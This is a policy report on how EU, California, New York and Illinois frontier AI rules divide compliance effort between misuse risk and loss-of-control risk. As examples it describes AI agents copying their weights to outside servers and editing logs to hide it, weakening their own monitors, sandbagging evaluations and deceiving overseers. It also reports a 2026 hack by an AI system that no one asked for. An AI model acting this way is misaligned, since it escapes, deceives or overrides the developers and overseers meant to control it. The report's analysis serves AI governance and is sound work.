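# Compliance obligations for loss-of-control risk and misuse risk in frontier AI regulation

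## The two kinds of risk, the rules in force and the claim to be tested

Frontier AI regulation is the law and official guidance that applies to the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that develop them. The European Union's duties took effect in August 2025 and California's in January 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed laws that take effect in January 2027. These laws address both misuse, where a person uses a model to do serious harm, and loss of control, where a model acts in ways that people cannot reliably direct or stop. Developers address both risks from the same budget, so a law that names both could still shift money, staff and computing power toward one of them. This report tests the claim that the shift favors misuse.

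### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse risk is the risk that a person uses a model to cause serious harm. For example, someone with a little laboratory training might want to release a pathogen but not know how to grow it, and a chatbot could guide him through the steps he would have got wrong. The model would be doing what its user wanted, and the danger would come from his intent.

Loss-of-control risk is the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. For example, an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks with little supervision) working on its developer's training code might find a plan to replace it, copy itself to a rented server and edit the logs to avoid detection. No malicious user is involved in this example. The usually suspected cause is misalignment, a model's tendency to act against what its developer or user intends, though an ordinary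 malfunction could have the same result.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes the two risks by their origin, with loss of control arising inside the system and misuse outside it. A filter that catches requests for weapon recipes therefore does not help against an agent that received no such request.

Misuse is fairly easy to define, but Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found loss of control harder to define when they compared existing definitions. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the science, reserves the term for cases with no clear path back to control. The definition in the EU's Code of Practice does not necessarily imply that the loss is permanent. A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is much broader and would include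 a system that merely operates beyond the scope its designers intended. Stix and colleagues suggest three degrees: "deviation" for events that are fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control for great damage that is difficult but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control for permanent catastrophe, such as human extinction.

These differences affect any count of resources. Much everyday debugging of agents would qualify as work on loss of control under the Senate bill's wording, while very little of a company's routine work would qualify under the strictest reading. Two people could therefore report opposite trends from the same staff list.

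A model can also carry out a cyberattack that nobody asked for. For example, an engineer might tell an agent to get the best score it can on a test, and the agent might work out that the answers are on another organisation's server and break in. The damage would look like a criminal's work, and criminals would want the same skill, but no person wanted the attack. Until 2026, this was hypothetical. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that an OpenAI system carried out a hack that year, and that California's law did not cover it.

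The most workable test for telling misuse from loss of control is whether a person intended the harm. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes roughly this distinction in its scheme for outside audits of AI companies. One category covers intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks, and another covers unintended behaviour, including harm from a system that pursues the wrong goal. By this test, a cyberattack that an AI system launches without being asked belongs with loss of control. The test does not put every incident in a single category. If a thief directs an agent to attack one bank and it goes on to attack forty others, the first attack is misuse but the others are not.

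### What a model can do and what it tends to do

The rules also refer throughout to model weights and safeguards. Model weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how a model turns input into output. Anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer's permission, so the developer would lose control of it if someone stole the weights or the model secretly copied them elsewhere. A safeguard is any measure that keeps a model's abilities from causing harm, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering what users type, monitoring what an agent does, or restricting who gets access.

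A framework is a developer's written policy for assessing and limiting severe risks. A model report applies that policy to a single model and describes the model's risks, tests and safeguards. Companies often publish this material as a "system card" or "model card".

A model's capabilities are what it can do, and its propensities are what it tends to do. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, gives hallucination (making things up) as an example of a propensity in its guide to the EU rules. Misuse risk depends mostly on capability, because the human supplies the intent. If a model can explain how to culture a dangerous virus and its safeguards fail, someone may eventually ask it for instructions. Loss of control requires a capable model that also tends to evade its constraints, in a setting where it can do so. A developer can test a model's knowledge of virology with a set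 of questions, but it is much less clear how to test for a tendency that might appear only when the model has real access and no one is watching. Stix and colleagues regard current understanding of these internal factors as too limited a basis for policy, so they focus on where companies deploy a model and what permissions they give it.

### The regimes

The legal meaning of "frontier model" depends mostly on how much computation went into training. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines it as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same definition. The EU's threshold for models with "systemic risk" is ten times lower, at 10^25.

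California's governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the law's starting date as January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act reached its final form on March 27, 2026, with amendments that brought it closer to California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Polk (2026) describes a two-tier structure in the New York law, with the heaviest obligations on large developers. Illinois came third, in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says its act follows the same structural template, and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that many of the obligations begin only in 2028.

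At the federal level, a White House framework would give officials up to 30 days to review certain models before wider release, according to MINT Lab's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026). The June 2026 executive order behind it calls the framework voluntary.

| Regime | Whom it covers | Since when | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on systemic risk | Providers of models above 10^25 operations | August 2, 2025 | Yes |
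| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Providers that sign it | Published July 10, 2025 | No, though following it counts as evidence of compliance with the Act |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | January 1, 2026 | Yes |
| US federal review before release | Developers of "covered frontier models" | Executive order of June 2026 | No, by its own terms |
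| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Starts January 1, 2027 | Yes, from that date |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Same thresholds as California | Starts January 1, 2027; many duties from 2028 | Yes, as each duty begins |

Of these regimes, only the EU Act and SB 53 are both binding and in force in December 2026. Any effect the New York and Illinois laws have had so far can only come from companies preparing early.

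SB 53 could also miss a very capable model, because its threshold measures computing power rather than ability. A company that has trained, or begun to train, one model above the threshold remains a "frontier developer", but no model below the threshold counts as a "frontier model" under the statute, however capable it is. Brundage and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the frontier by performance, as anything no more than a year behind the state of the art. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update the statute's definition.

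### Three readings of the claim

"The rules pull resources toward misuse" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them may be worthless for another.

The claim can mean that work on loss of control falls in absolute terms. For example, a company might move ten researchers from studying deceptive agents to building filters for biology questions because a regulator will ask about the filters. Showing this would require staff numbers or computing hours for each risk at the same company, before and after a rule took effect. It would also require some reason to think the rule caused the drop, since a reorganisation or a new product could have the same effect.

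It can also mean that work on loss of control grows while its share shrinks. Suppose a company has 100 people working on each risk and, two years later, 150 on loss of control and 450 on misuse. The share working on loss of control has fallen from 50% to 25%, even though 50 more people work on it. Whether that is bad depends on how fast the danger is growing, which informed people disagree about. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* rates the plausibility of loss-of-control scenarios as weak, which would make a smaller share look reasonable. Stix and colleagues think it highly unlikely that society will avoid such a threat forever.

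The third possibility is that the rules add nothing to work on loss of control because they only require what companies would have done anyway. The California legislature nearly conceded this in its findings for SB 53, which state that the major developers had already adopted and published frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. CSET's assessment of the EU Code is evidence against it, since it describes the Code's safety chapter as going far beyond industry practice at the time. It would help to know what companies would have done without the rule. The closest evidence would come from similar developers outside the law's reach, or from a test that a company began only when a duty required it. Even if the rules add nothing to work on loss of control, its share of the total could still fall, for example if a law adds fifty people to work on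 misuse and none to loss of control.

Public data are not nearly good enough to separate work on loss-of-control risk from work on misuse risk. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimated that safety work took about 6% of the company's AI research and development compute from July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The figure covers only one company for one week and combines all safety work. It may also miss much of the effort on misuse, since filters that run on customers' conversations could easily count as compute for serving customers rather than for research.

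Financial data are less detailed still. Epoch AI, a research group, divides spending at Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai into computing, staff and other costs, with no separate category for safety. Publications are another proxy. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* finds a robust decline in the safety share of Anthropic's output, but notes that the other teams may have started publishing more, which would lower the share even if no safety researchers changed jobs.

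Companies could keep better records. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log all its computing work, with the type of job, the model and the hours used. The proposal aims to distinguish work that makes models more capable from everything else, so its headline figure would not separate work on misuse from work on loss of control. The underlying log might, since the sample entries already include a category for monitoring and a model that looks like a misuse classifier.

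The rules list loss of control alongside misuse, but that does not mean the two receive equal effort. SB 53's findings mention "both malicious uses and malfunctions", with loss of control by name, and the EU Code includes loss of control on its short list of risks that every signatory must assess. One risk on a list may take an afternoon to assess with an existing test, while another may need a research programme. As GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains, SB 53 in particular relies on companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, which leaves much of the decision about effort until after the law is passed.

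Lopsided wording would not prove the claim either. Companies have commercial reasons to want agents that follow instructions, and might fund that work even if the law never mentioned it. They also face pressure from outside the statutes. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, concentrates on risks such as chemical and biological weapons and cybersecurity, whereas South Korea's AI Safety Institute includes loss of control in its mandate. A developer that expects questions from the American body has a reason to prepare for misuse whatever California law requires. The wording shows which work a company must do, but not how much the company spends on it or would have spent without the law.

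### Sorting the duties

The duties in these texts can still be sorted by the work they require. A duty is misuse-only if the work would be pointless in a world where nobody wanted to abuse a model. One example is screening users' requests for help with a nerve agent. A duty is loss-of-control-only if the work would be pointless in a world where models always did what their developers intended. One example is checking whether a model can get around the company's oversight. A duty is shared if the same piece of work would be worth doing in either world.

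Protecting model weights is the standard example of a duty that addresses both risks. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* notes that companies' frameworks prepare for misuse, misalignment and weight theft, and that some aspects of security would also help against AI misbehaviour inside the company. Testing how well a model can hack often addresses both risks too, because the result shows what a criminal could get out of the model and what the model could do unprompted. A duty to block criminals' requests for attack code addresses only misuse.

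Duties that cover both risks are the hardest to score, because a company can meet them while thinking only about misuse or only about loss of control. Defences against a foreign intelligence service are designed to stop an intruder from getting in, but an AI agent working on the company's own code already has access and a valid password. SB 53's security provision covers unauthorised transfers of unreleased weights by "internal or external parties", but developers decide how much to spend on each.

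## What the EU Code of Practice requires for each risk

The EU's binding duties on the most capable models are brief and mention neither misuse nor loss of control. Under Article 55 of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*), the provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack. A developer that had tested its model thoroughly for bioweapons knowledge and done nothing about loss of control could not tell from Article 55 alone whether it had complied. The Code of Practice contains the detailed requirements, so any greater emphasis on misuse would appear there.

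### The legal status of the Code

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission's page for the Code, carries the official text of its three chapters. Only the Safety and Security chapter deals with systemic risk; the other two cover transparency and copyright. The Commission calls the Code voluntary. Under Article 55, a company can rely on it to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard (a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request). A company that follows neither the Code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of meeting the same duties.

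Complying with the Code does not seem to give a company a presumption of conformity, though lawyers disagree. Such a presumption would leave the regulator to show that a company following the Code had broken the law anyway. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) says that compliance provides one, while Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) says that it does not. Article 55 attaches the presumption only to harmonised standards, and the Code's own objectives state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A signatory that did excellent work on misuse but only a token assessment of loss of control could therefore still face questions under Article 55 itself.

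Signing still has advantages. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is adequate, and the Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. *The AI Act’s GPAI Code* notes that the Commission also considers commitments under a code when it sets fines. Article 56 (also on artificialintelligenceact.eu) would let the Commission give a code general validity across the Union.

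In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories to the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 in all. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot had not signed. These four companies must still meet the Article 55 obligations for any model with systemic risk that they place on the EU market, but they have to work out their own way of doing so.

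The safety chapter will probably never apply to most of the signatories. The experts who chaired its drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the systemic-risk duties, according to their statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Any effect of the Code on spending would therefore be limited to a few developers.

Those developers also contributed to the text. More than a thousand stakeholders took part in the nine-month drafting process, and Gardhouse and colleagues report concerns that several leading US companies had privileged access toward the end and too much influence on the final version. If so, some of the wording may match what the companies already planned to do, and it would be harder to attribute any change in how they divide their effort to the Code.

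### How the Code defines the risks

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) defines the four specified systemic risks in an appendix. These include CBRN risk, which comes from "enabling chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents"; cyber offence, from "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems"; and loss of control, from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

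The Code's definitions of CBRN and cyber offence risks begin with "enabling", which implies that someone else carries out the attack, and both mention lower barriers to entry for malicious actors. The definition of harmful manipulation, the only other specified risk besides loss of control, also begins with "enabling", in this case the distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe and do. The definition of loss of control mentions no malicious actor and lists possible causes in the model itself, such as deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to having its goals changed.

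Three of the four risks are mainly about misuse, and the fourth is loss of control. If the rules treated all four equally and each took the same amount of work to assess, loss of control would get a quarter of the work and misuse would get most of the rest. A quarter might be the right share for loss of control, or even too much.

An unrequested cyberattack by an AI agent fits these definitions awkwardly. It points to loss of control because the developer has failed to direct the agent reliably, but it uses the skill that the developer measures under cyber offence. A company could reasonably assess the risk under either heading. If it chose cyber offence, it might measure how well the model hacks without asking when the model would hack unprompted.

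### One model through the cycle

Suppose a company is training a model that can write software for hours without supervision and answer advanced questions about viruses. The company must have its safety and security framework in place no later than four weeks after it notifies the Commission that the model qualifies as posing systemic risk, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. During training, it runs quick, often automated tests at points chosen in advance, such as each time the computing power used reaches a set amount. It must complete the full risk assessment and mitigation process before the model goes on the market.

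The company first lists possible systemic risks, working from broad types such as risks to public health or fundamental rights. It must then add the four specified risks, whatever its own list contains, so it cannot leave out loss of control because it seems far-fetched. For each risk, the company writes scenarios. In one, a graduate student might use the model to find out why his virus cultures keep dying. In another, the model might work on the company's own code and quietly weaken the program that monitors it.

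The company then analyses each risk. It gathers background information, for example from research papers and past incidents, and tests the model. The Code lists acceptable methods without tying them to particular risks, but some clearly suit one risk. A human uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model, suits the virus scenario. "Model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a bad trait so that researchers can study it, suit the scenario of the weakened monitor. The company also maps out how the harm could come about and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate can be a probability distribution or a single word such as "moderate".

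The company then decides whether to accept the risks by comparing its results with the risk tiers in its framework, leaving a safety margin for things it may have missed, including capabilities its tests failed to bring out. If the risks are acceptable, it may proceed. If the model gives too much help with viruses, the company must hold it back or restrict it, add safeguards such as a filter on biology questions, and repeat the process. The same applies if the result on the monitoring scenario is unacceptable, although it is less clear which safeguards the company should add.

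By the time a company launches a model, it must send the EU's AI Office a model report justifying the decision to release it. The report includes the relevant test results, at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. A company acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim report. The company must normally update the report at least every six months while the model is among the company's most capable models on the market.

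### Where the duties are equal

On paper, the virus scenario and the monitoring scenario get the same treatment at every step. For each specified risk, a company must develop scenarios, run state-of-the-art evaluations, estimate the risk, and define risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. If tiers are unsuitable for a risk outside the specified four, the company may use other criteria, but it has no such option for loss of control, which is one of the four. It must also estimate when it expects to have a model beyond the highest tier that its models have already reached. A developer must therefore give a range of dates for when its models might be able to escape oversight, and explain its assumptions, even if it has never thought seriously about the question.

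A company must meet these duties separately for each risk. A virology test reveals almost nothing about whether a model would tamper with its monitor, so the company needs another test, with other specialists, for loss of control. The duties are therefore good evidence that the Code covers loss of control, since a company that neglected it would have a visible gap in its report.

Companies must also bring in independent outside evaluators for each risk, with two exceptions. One covers a company that cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. This exception could matter more for loss of control than for biology or hacking, because loss-of-control evaluation is a younger field. Gardhouse and colleagues note that people able to evaluate AI agents are especially scarce, and that METR, a leading evaluation organisation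 focused almost entirely on risks from agents, has 30 staff. A company that relies on this exception must treat the missing outside evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the Code came out. The newer model must score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from small gains that do not materially add to the risk. There must also be no known difference, including in propensities, that would foreseeably make the risk materially worse. This shortcut is sensible for misuse, because a model that knows no more about viruses than its predecessor is unlikely to be much more useful to a terrorist. It works less well for loss of control, because a new training method could make a model more inclined to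 deceive its overseers without raising its benchmark scores. The model could still qualify for the exception if nobody had looked for that change.

### Wording that leans toward misuse

The Code's lean toward misuse is clearest in Measure 4.1, which requires companies to define risk tiers "in terms of model capabilities" and makes propensities optional. If two models are equally good at evading a monitor but only one ever tries, once in every 200 tasks, tiers based on capability alone would put them at the same level, although only that one is a problem today. This gap hardly arises with misuse, because the user supplies the intent. Capability tiers therefore capture most of what matters about misuse but only part of what matters about loss of control.

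There is a good argument for the drafters' choice of a capability threshold. A model that cannot evade a monitor is safe in that respect whatever its tendencies, and capability is easier to measure than a tendency the model might hide. If companies could define tiers by propensity alone, they might declare a very capable model safe because it behaved well in a few hundred tests. A capability threshold may therefore be the more cautious rule for loss of control too, as long as models remain below it. But once a model passes the threshold, the company must argue that its safeguards or the model's good behaviour make the risk acceptable, and the Code offers little help in judging that argument.

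Measure 3.2, the rule on testing, leaves a similar choice. It requires evaluations of a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects" (affordances are what the model has access to, such as tools). The "and/or" can be read as permission to test only capabilities. The Code also requires methods appropriate to the risk, which weakens that reading for loss of control but does not rule it out. Christoph Winter, the commentary's general editor, says in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the most consequential provisions on frontier AI have more than one reasonable interpretation.

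Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that are robust under adversarial pressure, and its two examples are jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks. A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its restrictions, and a fine-tuning attack removes them with a little extra training. The adversary in both examples is a person. The wording is broad enough to include a model that works against its own safeguards, but a compliance team working from the examples would start by hiring people to attack the filters.

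The rules for testers are also more specific about misuse than about loss of control. Under Appendix 3.2, evaluators must at least match the ability of the relevant "misuse actors" to draw dangerous performance out of the model. If the company's scenario involves a criminal gang that can remove the model's refusals, its testers must be able to remove them too. The Code sets no comparable minimum standard for loss of control, such as a test realistic enough that the model cannot distinguish it from ordinary work. The nearest equivalents are general requirements that evaluators match the tools and software with which people will use the model, and that their results be a fair guide to its behaviour outside the test.

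The Code's security requirements are also more specific about outside attackers than about AI models. Every company must defend against outside attackers, which the glossary describes as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and major attack infrastructure already in place. The Code classes AI models as possible insider threats too, but gives no comparable profile of what such a model could do. A company can use the glossary's profile to plan and budget for outside attacks, but has to work out for itself what threat a model might pose.

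The Code's timing rules are worded neutrally, but they may be the most important way it leans toward misuse risk. The full assessment is due before a model goes on the market, which is when outsiders can first misuse it. A model can escape its developer's control months earlier, while it is writing code inside the company. The Code requires continuous assessment throughout a model's life, including development, and its definition of "use" includes use by the developer. During development, however, the company must run only the quick tests, which do not have to meet the standards of rigour in Appendix 3. It has to investigate further only if those tests or other information give cause for concern.

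### Wording that leans toward loss of control

Other provisions would make little sense if they addressed only misuse. Evaluators must use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk that a model deceives them, for example by sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), and the glossary's definition of deception covers detecting an evaluation and underperforming on it. This duty arose from concern about misaligned models, but it also protects misuse tests, since a model that hid its knowledge of virology would make a biology evaluation worthless. It is one of the few provisions in the chapter under which spending on loss of control directly improves the work on misuse.

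Appendix 4.4 also requires companies to guard against the model itself. Samwald and colleagues define insider threats as hostile operations by people or AI models, including a model copying its own weights out of secure storage. Companies must reduce that risk with sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach, and must check training data for signs of tampering. They can substitute other measures only if those achieve the same objective. These requirements are more concrete than most of the chapter. The appendix also requires background checks and staff training, which are aimed at human insiders.

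Measure 7.5 requires companies to report material changes in the risk landscape to the AI Office. One of its examples is a model whose chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, has become harder for people to read. Developers monitor this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. A company that trained a model to reason in an unreadable shorthand would therefore have to report it, but would have to stop only if the loss of legibility made the overall risk unacceptable.

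Under Measure 7.1, the model report must contain or link to a specification of how the company intends the model to behave, including the principles it should follow and how it should rank conflicting instructions. Evaluators can measure misalignment against this specification. It must also list the topics on which the model should refuse instructions, which concerns misuse. The same measure requires a description of how the company uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. This is highly relevant to loss of control, because a misaligned model in such a role could affect its successors.

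The background lists in Appendix 1 also emphasize loss of control more than misuse. The capabilities that companies should consider as possible sources of risk include evading human oversight, self-replication and automating AI research. The ten propensities include power-seeking, colluding with other AI systems and acting without regard for the law. But companies use these lists only to identify risks. The rules for setting tiers and testing safeguards, which determine what a company must do next, focus more on misuse.

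### Safeguards against each risk

Gardhouse and colleagues examined how well the EU's rules address AI agents and reached different conclusions about assessment and mitigation. They consider the Code's approach to assessing agents comparatively comprehensive. They say it might, for example, require giving an agent a long job, such as handling customer requests, and watching whether it starts to pursue its objective in harmful ways as conditions change. They think even thorough tests have limits. When Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine, the researchers could not have foreseen all the tricks customers would use to derail it.

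They find the Code much weaker on mitigating loss of control than on mitigating misuse, for which it demands extensive prevention and cybersecurity measures. The Code recognises loss of control as a risk and lists several of its sources, but offers "little concrete guidance on mitigation". They find no discussion of model-level emergency stops or of protocols for overseeing agents. Beyond a brief reference to making a model's reasoning transparent, they say, the Code contains little on oversight measures specific to agents.

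Measure 5.1 of the Code gives eight examples of safeguards. Filtering inputs and outputs, training a model to refuse requests and limiting access to vetted users are mainly defences against misuse. Three others mainly address loss of control: removing training data that might produce bad propensities, making networks of agents safer, and defending against a model that subverts its other safeguards. The remaining two, tools for other companies and quantitative safety guarantees, could serve either purpose. Because all eight are examples, the Code does not strictly require a company to install a biology filter or an emergency stop.

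Mitigations for misuse are more ready to use than those for loss of control. A developer can buy or build a content filter this month, and probably has one already. The Code describes defences against a model that subverts its safeguards as "emerging", and nobody sells high-assurance guarantees about the behaviour of a frontier model. The Code requires "appropriate safety mitigations" for both risks, but a finished product may be enough for misuse, while loss of control may require open-ended research. It is therefore much easier for a company to know when it has met the duty for misuse.

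The way Gardhouse and colleagues sort the measures may also make the gap look wider than it is. They discuss protection against a model copying itself in their section on misuse, as part of preventing theft. If risks are sorted by whether a person intended the harm, a model that copies itself unprompted belongs under loss of control. Counting the sandbox requirement there gives loss of control at least one concrete and fairly firm safeguard, but guidance is still missing on how to supervise an agent that has legitimate access to a company's systems and uses it badly.

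They also argue that the misuse safeguards, such as filters and refusals, work best against a single harmful request and much less well when a malicious user spreads the harm over a long series of innocent-looking steps. If they are right, the Code handles chatbots better than agents, whether the user or the model is at fault. This weakness matters more for loss of control, because nearly all of its serious scenarios involve agents, while much misuse still consists of people asking a chatbot for things they should not have.

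### Staff, money and computing power

Measure 8.2 is the only part of the chapter that directly addresses how a company distributes resources among those responsible for risk. Management must oversee the allocation of staff, money, computing power and access to information, and the amounts must be "appropriate" for the systemic risks that the company's models pose. The measure sets no minimum and doesn't specify how to divide resources between risks. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, so the company initially decides the amount.

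A developer with 60 people working on biological and cyber misuse and five on loss of control would not breach Measure 8.2 by that split alone. The AI Office would have to show that five people were too few for the risk, and the main evidence about the size of the risk would be the company's own estimate, which those five people produced. A low estimate justifies a small team, which may be less likely to find anything that would raise the estimate. Under the Code's principle of proportionality, the degree of scrutiny should match the risk, so a low estimate could also justify less scrutiny and make the estimate even less likely to rise.

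Some provisions counteract this. Outside evaluators can disagree with the company's estimate, and the company sends their available reports to the AI Office with its model report, subject to confidentiality. The recitals also invoke the precautionary principle for risks where the science is too limited for a complete assessment, which describes loss of control better than most misuse. Appendix 3.4 requires adequate staff and computing budgets for the teams that run evaluations, and suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. A company would therefore find it hard to justify giving its loss-of-control team far less time than its biology team.

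The AI Office may already hold some of the figures needed to compare the resources companies devote to misuse and loss-of-control risk. Each model report must describe the access and other resources that the company gave its internal evaluation teams. If companies break this down by risk, officials could compare the hours and computing power used for CBRN tests with those used for loss-of-control tests, and track changes from one model to the next. The comparison would leave out staff who build filters or study misalignment, because the reporting duty covers only evaluation. Companies need to publish only a summary of the report, with sensitive commercial information removed, and only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

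Companies and officials can still give "appropriate" a firmer meaning without changing the text. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the drafting chairs also recommend that the Commission review the chapter regularly, for example every two years, and issue guidance in the meantime. Because the Code ties many duties to the "state of the art", better methods for testing or restraining misaligned models would raise its requirements without an amendment. Until such methods exist, the standard is more demanding for misuse, where methods are more advanced.

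### The main measures sorted

The table sorts the provisions by the work they require. "Separate work" means the duty applies equally to each specified risk, but a company has to carry it out again for each one.

| Provision | What a company must do | Which risk the work addresses | What the company decides for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures 2.1 and 2.2 | Identify all four specified risks and write scenarios for them | Separate work | How many scenarios, and in how much detail |
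| Measures 3.2 and 3.4 | Evaluate the model and estimate each risk | Separate work | The test methods, and whether to use numbers or words |
| Measure 4.1 | Set measurable risk tiers based on capabilities | Separate work, with a better fit to misuse | Where the tiers lie, and whether to include propensities |
| Measure 5.1 | Adopt safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure | Either, though the examples of pressure are misuse | Which safeguards to adopt |
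| Appendix 3.2, skill of testers | Match the ability of relevant misuse actors | Misuse only | Which actors are relevant |
| Appendix 3.2, deception | Minimise the risk that the model deceives its testers | Shared | The techniques |
| Appendix 3.5 | Bring in independent outside evaluators, unless an exception applies | Separate work | Whom to choose |
| Appendices 4.1 to 4.3 | Protect networks and unreleased model weights | Shared | Alternatives that achieve the same objective |
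| Appendix 4.4, sandboxes | Stop a model from copying itself out | Mainly loss of control, with some use against hijacked agents | Alternatives that achieve the same objective |
| Measure 7.1 | Supply a specification of the model's intended behaviour | Shared | What the specification contains beyond the required headings |
| Measure 7.5 | Report material changes, such as less legible reasoning | Mainly loss of control | Which changes are material |
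| Measure 8.2 | Provide appropriate staff, money, information and computing power | Either, with no set split | The amounts |

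## What California, New York and Illinois require for each risk

Three of the four specified risks in the EU Code are mainly about misuse. By contrast, the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 covers loss of control at least as much as misuse, and it excludes most AI help to human hackers. This definition sets the scope of nearly every duty in the act. New York and Illinois have copied much of the act, so the definition matters there too.

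### Three routes to catastrophe

In the statute, which AGORA reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, and a fall in a company's share price does not count. A frontier model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
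- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evade the control of its developer or its user.

The weapons route is misuse, because someone wants the weapon, and the evasion route is loss of control. The route for unsupervised attacks and crimes can be either. For example, an extortion gang might give an agent the addresses of 300 hospitals and leave it to break into them overnight. This is misuse because the gang intended the harm, and it fits the route because nobody supervised the agent. If an agent broke into the same hospitals because it was looking for the answers to a test, that would be loss of control under the same route.

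Suppose a hacker uses a model to find a flaw in hospital billing software, write the attack code and repair it when it fails. The attack does $2 billion of damage, which is large enough, but no route seems to cover it. He makes no CBRN weapon, he supervises the attack and approves every step, and the model does what he asks. A lawyer could argue that a jailbroken model has evaded its developer's control because it is doing what the developer trained it to refuse. That reading is a stretch because it is the user who evades the developer's control in a jailbreak.

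The gap is odd because the findings that open the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) list AI-enabled hacking among the dangers that prompted the act. The gap may also be shrinking. The act does not define "meaningful" oversight, and a hacker who checks on his agent once every six hours may not be providing any. As agents take on longer jobs, more criminal hacking will run without a person approving each step, so more of it will fall under the act.

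For now, a company could leave help to human hackers and harmful manipulation out of its framework and still address every catastrophic risk in California's definition. The EU Code includes harmful manipulation, but California does not mention it. The California definition fully covers only one kind of misuse, help with CBRN weapons. SB 53 is therefore weaker evidence than the Code that the rules give more weight to misuse than to loss of control. The difference is probably smaller in practice than in law, because tests of hacking skill are relevant to both risks.

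One exception in the definition narrows misuse further by excluding risks from information that a model outputs if people could find it in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. A developer whose model recites a published laboratory protocol can rely on this exception. The exception would rarely help a developer who had lost control of a model, because that danger comes from the model's actions.

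The words "foreseeable and material" probably make it easier for a company to leave out loss of control than misuse. The path to 50 deaths is fairly short from expert help with a pathogen, but longer and more speculative from an agent that copies itself to a rented server. A company that doubts the second path could conclude that it has no material loss-of-control risk to manage. The EU Code prevents this by requiring every signatory to assess loss of control. SB 53 does not require a company to assess each of the three routes separately.

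### The duties sorted by risk

Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, meaning those that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliates. Each must write, publish and follow a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. Most of these, such as applying mitigations, using outside assessors and deciding when to update the framework, can address either loss of control or misuse, depending on how the company applies them. The duty to secure unreleased model weights applies to both risks.

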